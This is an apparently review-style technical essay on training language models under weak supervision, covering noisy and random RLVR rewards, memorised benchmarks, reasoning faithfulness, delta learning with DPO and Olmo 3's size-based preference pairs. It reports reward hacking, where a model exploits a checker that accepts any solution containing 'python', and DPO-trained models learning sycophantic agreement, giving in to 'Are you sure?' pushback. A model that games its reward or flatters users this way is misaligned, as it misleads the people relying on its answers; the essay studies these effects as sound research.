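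Some of the "wrong" labels in such experiments are actually right. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked a set of supposedly incorrect labels that Shao and colleagues had made in a similar way. They used GPT-5 Pro to look for other valid answers and GPT-5 to compare answers written in different forms, and they inspected samples by hand. They discarded 16.4% of the labels because the original key had listed only one of several valid answers or the checker had missed an equivalent form. Rahman and colleagues don't describe a similar check. If the same share of their "wrong" labels were right, a nominal corruption rate of 70% would really be about 59%.

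When Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only the truly wrong labels, it scored 9 points lower than the same model trained on correct labels. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

These results conflict less with those of Rahman and colleagues than the title of Zhu and Kang's paper suggests. With one attempt per problem, even Zhu and Kang's model trained entirely on wrong labels scored higher than before training. It still did worse than a model trained on correct labels, so whether it looks robust depends on the baseline. With several attempts per problem, it scored lower than before training, so the wrong labels had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

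Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. They summarise random errors with the quantity

J = 1 − (share of wrong solutions accepted) − (share of correct solutions rejected)

A checker that reverses 40% of its verdicts at random rewards correct solutions 60% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time, so its J is 0.2. On average, training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. In one cited experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with flips on 30%, where J is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

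Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. In a controlled arithmetic task, a model trained with a checker that accepted any solution containing the word "python" reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. A weak supervisor's mistakes are probably more like these than like random errors, because they come from misunderstandings that recur across problems. In 2023, Burns and colleagues found something similar with imitation, where students hardly improved on supervisors whose errors they could reproduce.

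Rahman and colleagues trained models without labels on 1,024 problems, using two proxy rewards. One, majority voting, rewarded answers that matched the most common answer among 16 samples. The other rewarded the model's confidence in the text it generated. Majority voting helped only the Qwen maths models, in mathematics and science, and rewarding confidence led to collapse in every case. Under majority voting, Qwen2.5-3B eventually gave 0 as its final answer to science questions even when its working had reached the correct result (explained in a later section).

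### Rewards that carry no information

Shao and colleagues went further by giving rewards unrelated to whether the answer was right. In one condition, they decided by coin toss whether to reward each solution. The following gains on MATH-500 are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 points |
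| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Random rewards rarely helped models outside the Qwen family. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct answers. So a large gain for a Qwen model on MATH-500 doesn't show that the model learned anything from the reward. Rahman and colleagues got a gain of 21.0 points from eight graph puzzles, almost the same as the gain from random rewards for the same model, although the experiments differ in other ways.

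Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the model's use of Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" produced much of the gain without training, raising accuracy by 15 points. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they report that an irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4 points over the standard prompt.

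It is less obvious why random rewards would strengthen a habit, since the advantages average out to zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping in GRPO, which limits how far each update can move a token's probability, usually to within 20% of its earlier value. Above the upper limit, rewards no longer raise the probability, but penalties still lower it. Below the lower limit, penalties no longer lower it, but rewards still raise it.

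*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper clipping limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit ever acts, and random rewards tend to make the token more likely. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and the effects of the two limits roughly cancel out. Clipping therefore favours what the model already does with high probability.

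When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the steady rise disappeared, though some runs still improved or declined by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping under random rewards makes a model more confident, but dispute that clipping explains the gains in accuracy. Clipping can't explain much of what Rahman and colleagues found either, because they made only one update per batch of solutions, so clipping would have had little effect.

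### Whether the gains come from memorised tests

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test released after the Qwen models, Qwen's completion rate dropped to zero.

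Wu and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards improved its performance steadily, while random rewards produced small and unstable gains at best. They conclude that on MATH-500 the random rewards mainly helped the model retrieve memorised answers.

They also found that wrapping problems in the official chat format sharply lowered the Qwen base models' scores, so some of the apparent gain from training only reversed that drop. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) criticise low starting scores more broadly. They found discrepancies between the baselines in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and official or standardised results for the same models.

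Memorisation does not fully explain the gains from random rewards, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such gains on synthetic arithmetic problems with OLMo 2, whose developers have released copies from many stages of pretraining. They compared a copy from the end of general pretraining with one from 5 billion tokens into the next stage, which used a selected mixture of higher-quality and task-focused text. They trained each copy in 16 runs, using the same solutions and the same random rewards for both. When the later copy had written the solutions, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

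The solutions and rewards were the same, so the difference must come from the models. A model's current accuracy is also a poor guide to how much it can gain. Two other OLMo copies both started at 3.5%, but with correct rewards their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

Random rewards are still not a usable training method, because results vary greatly between runs. When the later copy trained on solutions from the earlier one, its best run reached 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. A supervisor would need correct answers to identify the best run.

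The objection that gains under weak rewards reflect Qwen's pretraining is therefore largely right, but other models can show the same effect after suitable pretraining. In the later conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues recommend testing several model families and running a random reward as a control. Rahman and colleagues tested several families but didn't run the random-reward control, so their experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the few or faulty labels and how much almost any reward would have brought out.

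### Diversity and faithful reasoning

Rahman and colleagues first considered whether models that saturate early explore too few ways of solving a problem. They had GPT-4o group 16 solutions to each problem by strategy. Llama's solutions to the eight maths problems scored as more diverse than Qwen's, although Llama generalised worse.

The way they calculate the score may explain part of this. With K groups of solutions, it is

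diversity = (exp(H) − 1) / (K − 1)

where H is the entropy of the groups' shares, a measure of how evenly the solutions are spread. A model that uses two strategies eight times each gets the maximum score of 1. A model that uses one strategy 13 times and three others once each gets only 0.33, although it has found twice as many strategies. The score therefore measures how evenly a model spreads its attempts, and a high score does not require many strategies.

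A better predictor was reasoning faithfulness, the extent to which the written steps support the final answer. OpenAI's o3 scored each response 1 if the steps led coherently to the answer, 0.5 if they had serious gaps, and 0 if they did not support it. A faithful response could still have a wrong answer. In the café problem, a solution that counts two meals and answers £26 is faithful, while one that works out 4 × 13 = 52 and then answers £26 is not.

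In mathematics, Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did. Rahman and colleagues take this as evidence that Llama had memorised many of the answers to its training problems. But faithfulness alone did not distinguish the models in every subject, since all of them scored high in science, and Qwen and Llama scored about the same on graph puzzles. The researchers had to measure diversity among the faithful solutions only to distinguish the models in all three subjects.

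They arrived at this combined measure after seeing which models had succeeded, and they had only a few pairs of models and subjects to compare, so it needs to be tested on new models. The reliability of the judge, o3, is also uncertain. Two other AI judges agreed with it fairly well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75 and 0.65), but this check covered only a small sample of outputs from one Qwen model.

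Faithfulness could still be useful to a weak supervisor, because judging whether a solution supports its own answer doesn't require knowing the correct answer. In mathematics, the difference between Llama and Qwen also appeared when the researchers counted all responses, correct or not. But o3 was far more capable than the small models it judged. Roytburg and colleagues found that weaker models struggle to use the best models' traces, which suggests that a weak judge would have a harder time.

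### Preparing a model that had failed

If pretraining and faithful reasoning determine whether weak rewards work, more of both should help Llama learn from such rewards. Rahman and colleagues tested this on the base version of Llama3.2-3B. They pretrained one copy further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another unchanged. They then fine-tuned each copy in two ways on the same 43,500 maths prompts, either with long reasoning traces or with only the final written solutions.

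The solutions without traces still included some working. In the paper's example, the solution has five steps and lacks only the long passage of thinking before them. The comparison is therefore between a model given both the thinking and the finished solution and one given only the finished solution.

Each version then went through reinforcement learning in three separate settings: with eight examples, with majority voting as the reward, and with 70% of the labels corrupted.

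| Preparation | Eight examples | Majority vote | 70% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Reasoning traces | Modest gain | Modest gain | No meaningful gain |
| Maths pretraining, then solutions only | No substantial gain | No substantial gain | Modest gain |
| Maths pretraining, then reasoning traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

The standard instruction-tuned Llama stayed flat or declined in all three settings. Fine-tuning on traces also made the model's reasoning more faithful and let it improve for longer before saturating, and further pretraining strengthened both effects. This experiment is more direct evidence that preparation matters than the comparison between Qwen and Llama, because all four versions started from the same model. It does not show that faithfulness itself caused the gains, since the traces could also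 have taught the model to write longer solutions or to check its work.

The preparation also gave the model strong supervision, so only the last stage of training was weakly supervised. Before Llama3.2-3B saw its eight labelled problems, it had trained on tens of thousands of reasoning traces from OpenThoughts-114K. DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger reasoning model, generated these traces, and Rahman and colleagues kept only those that ended in a correct answer.

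That might still suit a realistic plan in which people could check solutions to problems within their ability, use those solutions to teach a model to reason, and then rely on weak rewards for harder problems. But the experiment doesn't test that plan, because the filter kept only problems the model could already solve some of the time, and the preparation and the rewards both concerned mathematics.

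A closer test of weak supervision would replace the DeepSeek-R1 traces with unchecked traces from a model weaker than Llama. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest this could work, since their students improved even when trained on weak teachers' traces that ended in wrong answers. But those teachers had trained with an answer key, so a complete test would also have to remove the key from the teacher's training.

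## Preference pairs and the quality delta

A supervisor who can't tell whether an answer is right may still know which of two answers is better. But in the 2023 reward-modelling experiments, students gained little from a weak model's comparisons. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) avoid such comparisons by building pairs in which they already know which answer is better, for instance by pairing a small model's answer with one from an even smaller model.

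They claim that a model can improve from such pairs even when neither answer is better than its own, provided one is better than the other. They call the difference the quality delta. To state the claim exactly, they use a utility μ(x, y), which scores an answer y to a prompt x and can stand for anything one wants more of. For a model M and a pair in which the chosen answer has the higher utility, the hypothesis has two conditions:

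1. **Low absolute utility.** The chosen answer is no better than what M can already produce, so SFT on it makes M worse or at best doesn't help.
2. **Extrapolated gain.** Preference learning on the pair takes M beyond the utility of the chosen answer.

Since M starts out at least as good as the chosen answer, the test in practice is whether training on the pair improves M. The hypothesis is only that some pairs do this, so one clear success confirms it, even if other pairs make M worse. It is therefore more useful to ask which pairs improve M.

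Geng and colleagues first saw the effect in UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 had scored. They removed every answer from a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what remained. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. However, GPT-4, a strong judge, had determined which answer in each pair was better, so this was only preliminary evidence for the effect.

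### Why DPO can go past the chosen answer

For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r to the same prompt, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(β [log π(c)/π_ref(c) − log π(r)/π_ref(r)])

Here π(c) is the probability that the model in training gives to the chosen answer, and π_ref(c) is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become during training, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. Their difference is the margin. The logistic function σ turns the margin, multiplied by β, into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is small when that number is close to 1. With a larger β, a smaller margin is enough to make the loss small, so the model tends to stay closer to the frozen copy.

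Suppose β is 1, and the chosen answer starts with a probability of 2% and the rejected one with 1%. The model and its copy are still identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Training then lowers these probabilities to 1% and 0.1%. The margin is now log 0.5 − log 0.1 = 1.61, and the loss has fallen to 0.18, although the chosen answer is only half as likely as before. The SFT loss, −log π(c), would have risen from 3.9 to 4.6.

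SFT therefore ties the model to the chosen answer, and DPO doesn't. If both answers lose probability, other answers must gain it, and these may be better than either. Nothing in the loss guarantees that they are. Nor does the margin have a maximum. A wider one always lowers the loss, if by less and less, so the learning rate and the amount of data decide how far the model moves. (Geng and colleagues use a common variant that divides each log-ratio by the length of its answer in tokens.)

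Suppose that in the café problem the chosen answer counts four meals but miscalculates 4 × 13 as £42, while the rejected answer counts two meals and gets £26. A student that can already get the correct answer, £52, gains nothing from imitating either. DPO pushes it towards counting every combination, which is useful, but also towards the wrong product, which appears only in the chosen answer. The pair helps only if, elsewhere in the data, rejected answers contain such arithmetic errors at least as often as chosen ones.

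### An experiment with bold headings

Geng and colleagues used the number of bold section headings in an answer as the utility, because a program can count them and the delta can be controlled exactly. When asked to include bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. The researchers had the same model write training answers with exact numbers of sections, then trained it on 16,384 examples in several ways.

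| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Sections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 sections | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 sections | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

Imitating answers with three sections brought the model down towards three. Preferring three sections to two took it to 81, though no answer in the data had more than three. The last two rows are controls. Reversed pairs reduced the number of sections and equal pairs left it almost unchanged, so the increase came from the direction of the delta and not from DPO as such. (SFT on nine sections also overshot, so imitation doesn't hold a model to an exact count either.)

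An answer with 81 sections scores very well on the chosen measure, but it is ruined for a reader. In the example that Geng and colleagues print, the number of sections rose from 5 to 89 because the model put nearly every word in bold. Comparing three sections with two doesn't show the model where to stop, because no answer in the data has too many. If a supervisor had used headings as a proxy for good organisation, the model would have passed the best point long before training ended, and the loss would not have shown it.

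### A model's own answers

The second controlled experiment varied general quality instead of headings. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family each answered 50,000 prompts, always taking the most likely next token. Geng and colleagues then trained the larger model to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's. This guarantees the first condition, because the chosen answers are the student's own and so exactly match its quality.

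The student's average over the eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the student's own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The researchers selected the training settings on GSM8K alone, so the other seven benchmarks are a fair test.

The gain is small, however. Seven of the eight scores rose, but half of the net improvement came from IFEval, and the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, fell by 1.3 points. The comparison with the reversed pairs is better evidence than the gain, because the answers, prompts and algorithm were the same and changing only which answer counted as better made a difference of 1.1 points.

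### Post-training without a strong judge

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on Tülu 3, a full training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that turns Llama base models into assistants. For its preference stage, models with up to 72 billion parameters answered about 270,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers, at a cost of roughly $10,000. DPO on the resulting pairs improved the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

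The researchers kept this student and the prompts but replaced all the answers. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct wrote every chosen answer, and the 1.5B version wrote every rejected one. They used no judge. They also tried two weaker pairs of models. The averages below cover eleven benchmarks.

| Model | Average | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT (student) | 57.2 | 31.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 |
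| Qwen 3B | 57.5 | 63.1 | 77.7 | 64.0 |
| Student after Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 83.4 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3B | 55.5 | 39.6 | 75.7 | 76.5 |
| Student after Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 40.9 | 81.5 | 75.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 45.8 | 41.6 | 66.2 | 44.2 |
| Student after Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 72.5 |
| Student after the original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 42.6 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

Training on the best pair gave an average of 63.4, about the same as the 63.0 from the data built with GPT-4o. The recipe also raised the average of another student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's own judged data.

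The averages make the chosen answers look weaker than they were. Qwen 3B and the student had nearly the same average, but Qwen scored twice as high on MATH and was ahead on seven of the eleven benchmarks. Only about 15% of the total gain came from the four benchmarks where the student started ahead. On the other seven, the student may simply have learned from a better model, although on some, such as GSM8K, it ended up outscoring Qwen.

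The weakest pair gives cleaner evidence. Qwen 1.5B scored no higher than the student on ten of the eleven benchmarks, yet training on its answers improved the student on eight of those ten. The average gain across the ten was about 1.4 points, much less than the headline 6.2, but imitation is very unlikely to have produced it.

### How large the delta has to be

The Qwen 2.5 family has seven instruction-tuned models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which form 21 pairs. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on answers from each pair, with the larger model's answers always marked as preferred. They measured the quality delta by having GPT-4o score 10,000 answers from each model on a scale from 1 to 5.

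The student's results improved with the delta up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers mattered less than one would expect. Once the chosen model was about as good as the student, better answers added little, and DPO with answers from the 3-billion model beat SFT with answers from the 72-billion one. (Part of the reason may be that the student had already imitated strong answers, including some from GPT-4o.)

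Two pairings of models left the student below its starting score: the 72-billion-parameter model supplied the chosen answers, and either the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model supplied the rejected ones. Both the chosen and rejected answers became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that both were much better than anything the student usually wrote, so that training the student against the rejected ones suppressed good behaviour.

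Within one family, a small delta probably means in most cases that both models are large, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a small delta from that of a rejected answer that is too good. With a weak supervisor, rejected answers are unlikely to be too good, but small deltas are a real problem, because answers of nearly equal quality are the easiest for a supervisor to produce and the hardest to rank.

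### The supervision behind "larger is better"

Labelling the pairs by model size removes the need for a judge, but it still relies on earlier judgements about which model is better. When GPT-4o relabelled the best data set, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and training on its labels gave a score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size rule. So the rule is about as useful as a strong judge here. But people know that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is better than the 1.5-billion one because they have tested both on questions with known answers. Qwen's developers had also trained both models to follow instructions, so the models' responses reflect that supervision too.

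Choosing the training settings also requires correct answers. For the main comparison, Geng and colleagues tried four learning rates, two values of β and four data-set sizes, then ran the best combination with five random seeds and kept the best run. They describe no separate validation benchmarks for this experiment. The developers of Tülu 3 also pick the best of several seeds, so the comparison is reasonable, but a lead of 0.4 points means little. A supervisor without benchmarks would have to guess these settings, and too much training in one direction can produce results like the 81 headings.

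Size is a guide to general quality, but a larger model isn't better on every trait. On three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 57.6, below the 1.5-billion model's 71.1. Training the student to prefer the larger model's answers lowered its score from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues attribute this drop to the reversed delta, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3B resisted jailbreaks better than Llama 1B and the student trained on that pair still fell to 82.0. Training on the original Tülu 3 pairs also lowered the score, to 79.1, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts shared by all these data sets are part of the cause.

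### Size-based pairs in Olmo 3

Within months, Ai2 used the method in a major open model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the model family's technical report, describes a preference stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. For the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, this stage used 200,000 prompts, with chosen traces generated by Qwen3 32B and rejected ones by Qwen3 0.6B. A member of the team notes in the Interconnects newsletter post *Olmo 3* that Hugging Face had arrived at a very similar method for SmolLM3.

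Ai2 tested the pairs on a 7-billion-parameter development model.

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 |
| After further SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

The result reproduces the contrast between imitation and preference learning, but without weak supervision. Qwen3 32B scored 13 points higher than the student, so these pairs meet only the second part of the first condition, that SFT on the chosen answers doesn't help. Ai2's developers conjecture that those answers were weaker than the data the student had already imitated. The experiment shows that a student can still gain from answers through DPO when imitating them no longer helps. This is useful to developers, but it is little evidence about supervisors weaker than the student.

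The gains from DPO lasted through reinforcement learning. After 1,000 steps, the model trained with DPO scored 74.1, compared with 71.9 for the model that skipped it, with one run of each.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version without long reasoning traces, Ai2 combined size-based pairs with pairs judged by GPT-4.1. The judged pairs provide separate evidence that the delta matters. Replacing the older models that wrote the answers with better ones did not improve the average benchmark score (55.4, against 55.5 with the older models). The developers suspected that the answers had all become so good that they differed too little in quality. The average rose to 57.4 when they always included weak models in the pool and rejected the worst answer each time. Size-based pairs alone gave 57.6, and the two kinds together gave 60.4, although more than two thirds of that last increase came from BIG-Bench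 Hard.

Ai2 also had to limit how much the training changed the student. On two benchmarks, scores stopped improving or fell once the student had trained on more than 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME scores were still rising. The larger model's answers also tended to be longer, and students learned to write longer answers too, so Ai2 removed chat pairs in which the two answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. Ai2 based both decisions on tests of the trained models.

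### Traits that come along with quality

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that Olmo 3 showed sycophantic agreement, a trait much harder to see in the data than length. They asked models factual questions, objected to correct answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often a model switched to a wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

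When Blank and colleagues repeated the DPO stage with only the size-based pairs, the student gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the same pairs were reversed. SFT on the chosen answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. The increase probably comes from the difference between the two Qwen models, since the larger one gives in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

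Yet the pairs look harmless. Only 4% contain more than one turn of conversation, and an AI judge found that the chosen answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples didn't bring the rate down. A supervisor could read thousands of these pairs and approve every label, whereas reading a few pairs would have been enough to see the direction of training in the case of the bold headings.

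Preference training can also change a model in ways too odd for anyone to think of testing for. In work on tracing such changes to the preference data, Ai2 reports that preference training made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and kill the fish by passing gas.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that using one fixed pair of models makes such side effects likely. Take any feature of style, and let p_c and p_r be the shares of the chosen and the rejected model's answers that have it. Someone who looks only at that feature can identify the chosen answer with accuracy

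½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the chosen answer can be identified from bullet points alone 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't weaken this correlation. The student can therefore widen its margin by learning the larger model's style, without becoming better at the task.

To test this, they took the prompts from a judged data set made for OLMo-2-1B and had fixed pairs of models write new answers. The judged data improved OLMo-2-1B-SFT by an average of 4.8 points over four benchmarks, while the size-based data built from the new answers lowered its score by 0.1 points, averaged over several pairs. On six other students, the data from one Qwen3 pair either lowered scores or improved them little or not at all, and did worse than the judged data.

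This contradicts Geng and colleagues' finding that size-based pairs matched the judged data for OLMo-2-7B. The experiments used students of different sizes and answers written by different models. Curci and colleagues also followed a stricter procedure, selecting their settings on separate evaluation data. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which explains the disagreement.

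The evidence on style is suggestive but indirect. In the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen answer was longer about 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the judged data. In the OLMo 2 pairs, the lengths were about equal and the results were still poor, but a simple classifier could often distinguish the two models' answers to maths problems by their formatting. Curci and colleagues didn't test the effect of style directly by removing these differences and retraining.

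They instead drew the answers from nine models, still without judging individual answers. Some small models are better than larger ones from other families, so they ranked the nine by their scores on three benchmarks rather than by size. The method therefore uses the models' known scores explicitly, while the size rule relies on them only implicitly. Using nine models improved the average result for three of the four students they tried, though it remained well below the result from the judged data.

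## Why a pair of weak answers can carry a useful signal

Training a stronger student to prefer a weak answer over a weaker one improved the student in some experiments and harmed it in others. Geng and colleagues prove a theorem about when this training should help. The theorem concerns logistic regression, which is far simpler than a language model, but that simplicity makes it possible to calculate exactly what a student can learn from two weak teachers.

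### Subtracting one weak teacher from another

In the theorem, each question is a list of d random numbers, and a model is a list of d weights. The model multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is positive. One particular list of weights always gives the right answer. If one pictures every model as an arrow in d-dimensional space, its accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the true one:

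accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°

Let a be the cosine of that angle, so a perfect model has a = 1 and one that guesses at random has a = 0. Suppose the student has a_0 = 0.8, the better teacher a_c = 0.3 and the weaker teacher a_r = 0.1. Their accuracies are about 80%, 60% and 53%.

Both teachers answer every question, and the student trains to make the better teacher's answer more likely and the weaker teacher's less likely. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel and the student doesn't change. When they disagree, the student's weights shift to favour the better teacher's answer. On average, the shift points in the direction

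v = better teacher's arrow − weaker teacher's arrow

with both arrows scaled to length 1. Each arrow has a part that points along the truth, of length 0.3 or 0.1 here, and a part that points elsewhere, which is the source of the teacher's errors. The difference v therefore has a part of length 0.2 pointing along the truth. This part is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however bad both are. Any errors that the teachers share equally cancel.

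Individual labels can be very unreliable. If the teachers' errors are unrelated in this example, the teachers disagree on about half the questions, and the better one is right on only 57% of those. When two teachers disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, but two language models can disagree and both be wrong, so a pair of their answers may carry less information than a pair in the theorem.

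Most of v still consists of the teachers' errors, which do harm if they point the same way as the student's own. Geng and colleagues show that training can improve the student, with high probability, if the following quantity is positive:

κ = (a_c − a_r)(1 − a_0²) − a_0 × overlap

The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the difference between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The overlap is the inner product of the error parts of the student and v. It is zero if the two are perpendicular and positive if v would push the student further into its existing errors.

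In the example, the signal is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. An overlap of 0.05 subtracts 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, which leaves κ = 0.032, so the student can improve. An overlap of 0.12 subtracts 0.096, which gives κ = −0.024. The guarantee then no longer holds, and the average update makes the student worse from the first step, even though the better teacher's lead is unchanged. The break-even overlap is 0.09. With the same teachers and a student that is 90% accurate (a_0 = 0.95), the signal would be only about 0.02.

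### Many dimensions and a short training run

Two directions chosen at random in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the overlap in this example is typically about 0.08 (one standard deviation) in 100 dimensions, which is close to the break-even point, and about 0.008 in 10,000 dimensions. Geng and colleagues give the case of a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs satisfy the condition.

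Training also has to stop in time. In the worked example, v has a length of about 1.4, of which only 0.2 points along the truth. The harm from moving sideways grows with the square of the distance, while the benefit from moving along the truth grows in proportion to it, so a step along v helps only if it is small. If the student trains about twice as far as the best stopping point, it loses the whole gain. If it continues indefinitely, its arrow turns to point along v and its accuracy falls to about 55%, below that of the better teacher.

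The gain at the best stopping point is tiny. With no overlap, the student in the worked example improves from 79.5% to 79.6%, and the one in Geng and colleagues' example from 80.0% to 80.2%. The theorem therefore explains why the direction can be right, but not why a student would gain six points, as the one trained on Qwen pairs did. The stopping time in the theorem also depends on κ, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true weights.

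Using several pairs of teachers should help, because they all share the part of the signal that points toward the truth, while their unrelated errors partly average out. In the worked example, averaging four unrelated pairs would roughly quadruple the best gain. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B separately on answers from three pairs of weaker models and stored each result as an adapter, a small set of changes to the model's weights. The best single pair raised the average over four reasoning benchmarks from 72.5 to 77.2, and merging all three adapters raised it to 79.3.

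Training on all three data sets together gave only 74.9, about the average of the three separate results. The theorem does not predict this, because in its setting joint training also averages the directions. Merging the adapters by plain averaging scored 76.5, below the best single pair. The score of 79.3 required first rotating the adapters' components into alignment.

### When the better teacher shares the student's mistakes

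The theorem's least realistic assumption is that errors are random. An error that all three models share equally does no harm, because subtracting one teacher from the other cancels it. But the argument fails when the better teacher shares more of the student's errors than the weaker teacher does, because v then contains those errors.

A formula from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, makes it possible to see this in the café problem, where the correct answer is £52. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from two models, the DPO loss is lowest when

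new probability ∝ old probability × (chosen model's probability / rejected model's probability)^(1/β)

Suppose β is 1, the chosen model finds the right answer 30% of the time, and the rejected model finds it 10% of the time. The table compares two ways the models might distribute their wrong answers.

| Answer | Student before | Chosen, rejected (similar errors) | Student after | Chosen, rejected (student's error more common in chosen) | Student after |
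|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £52 | 60% | 30%, 10% | 85% | 30%, 10% | 59% |
| £42 | 30% | 35%, 45% | 11% | 40%, 10% | 40% |
| £26 | 10% | 35%, 45% | 4% | 30%, 80% | 1% |

In the first case, the student becomes far more accurate than the chosen model, which is usually wrong. In the second, the chosen model is just as accurate as in the first, but it and the student have the same most common mistake, which the rejected model seldom makes. The student ends up slightly less accurate and much more likely to answer £42.

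Pan and colleagues instead conclude from their formula that the quality of the chosen answers limits what DPO can achieve. In their example, β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the student itself, so the old probability and the rejected model's probability cancel, and the student ends up matching the chosen model. But in delta learning the rejected answers usually come from a model much weaker than the student, and under the same formula the student can then surpass the chosen model.

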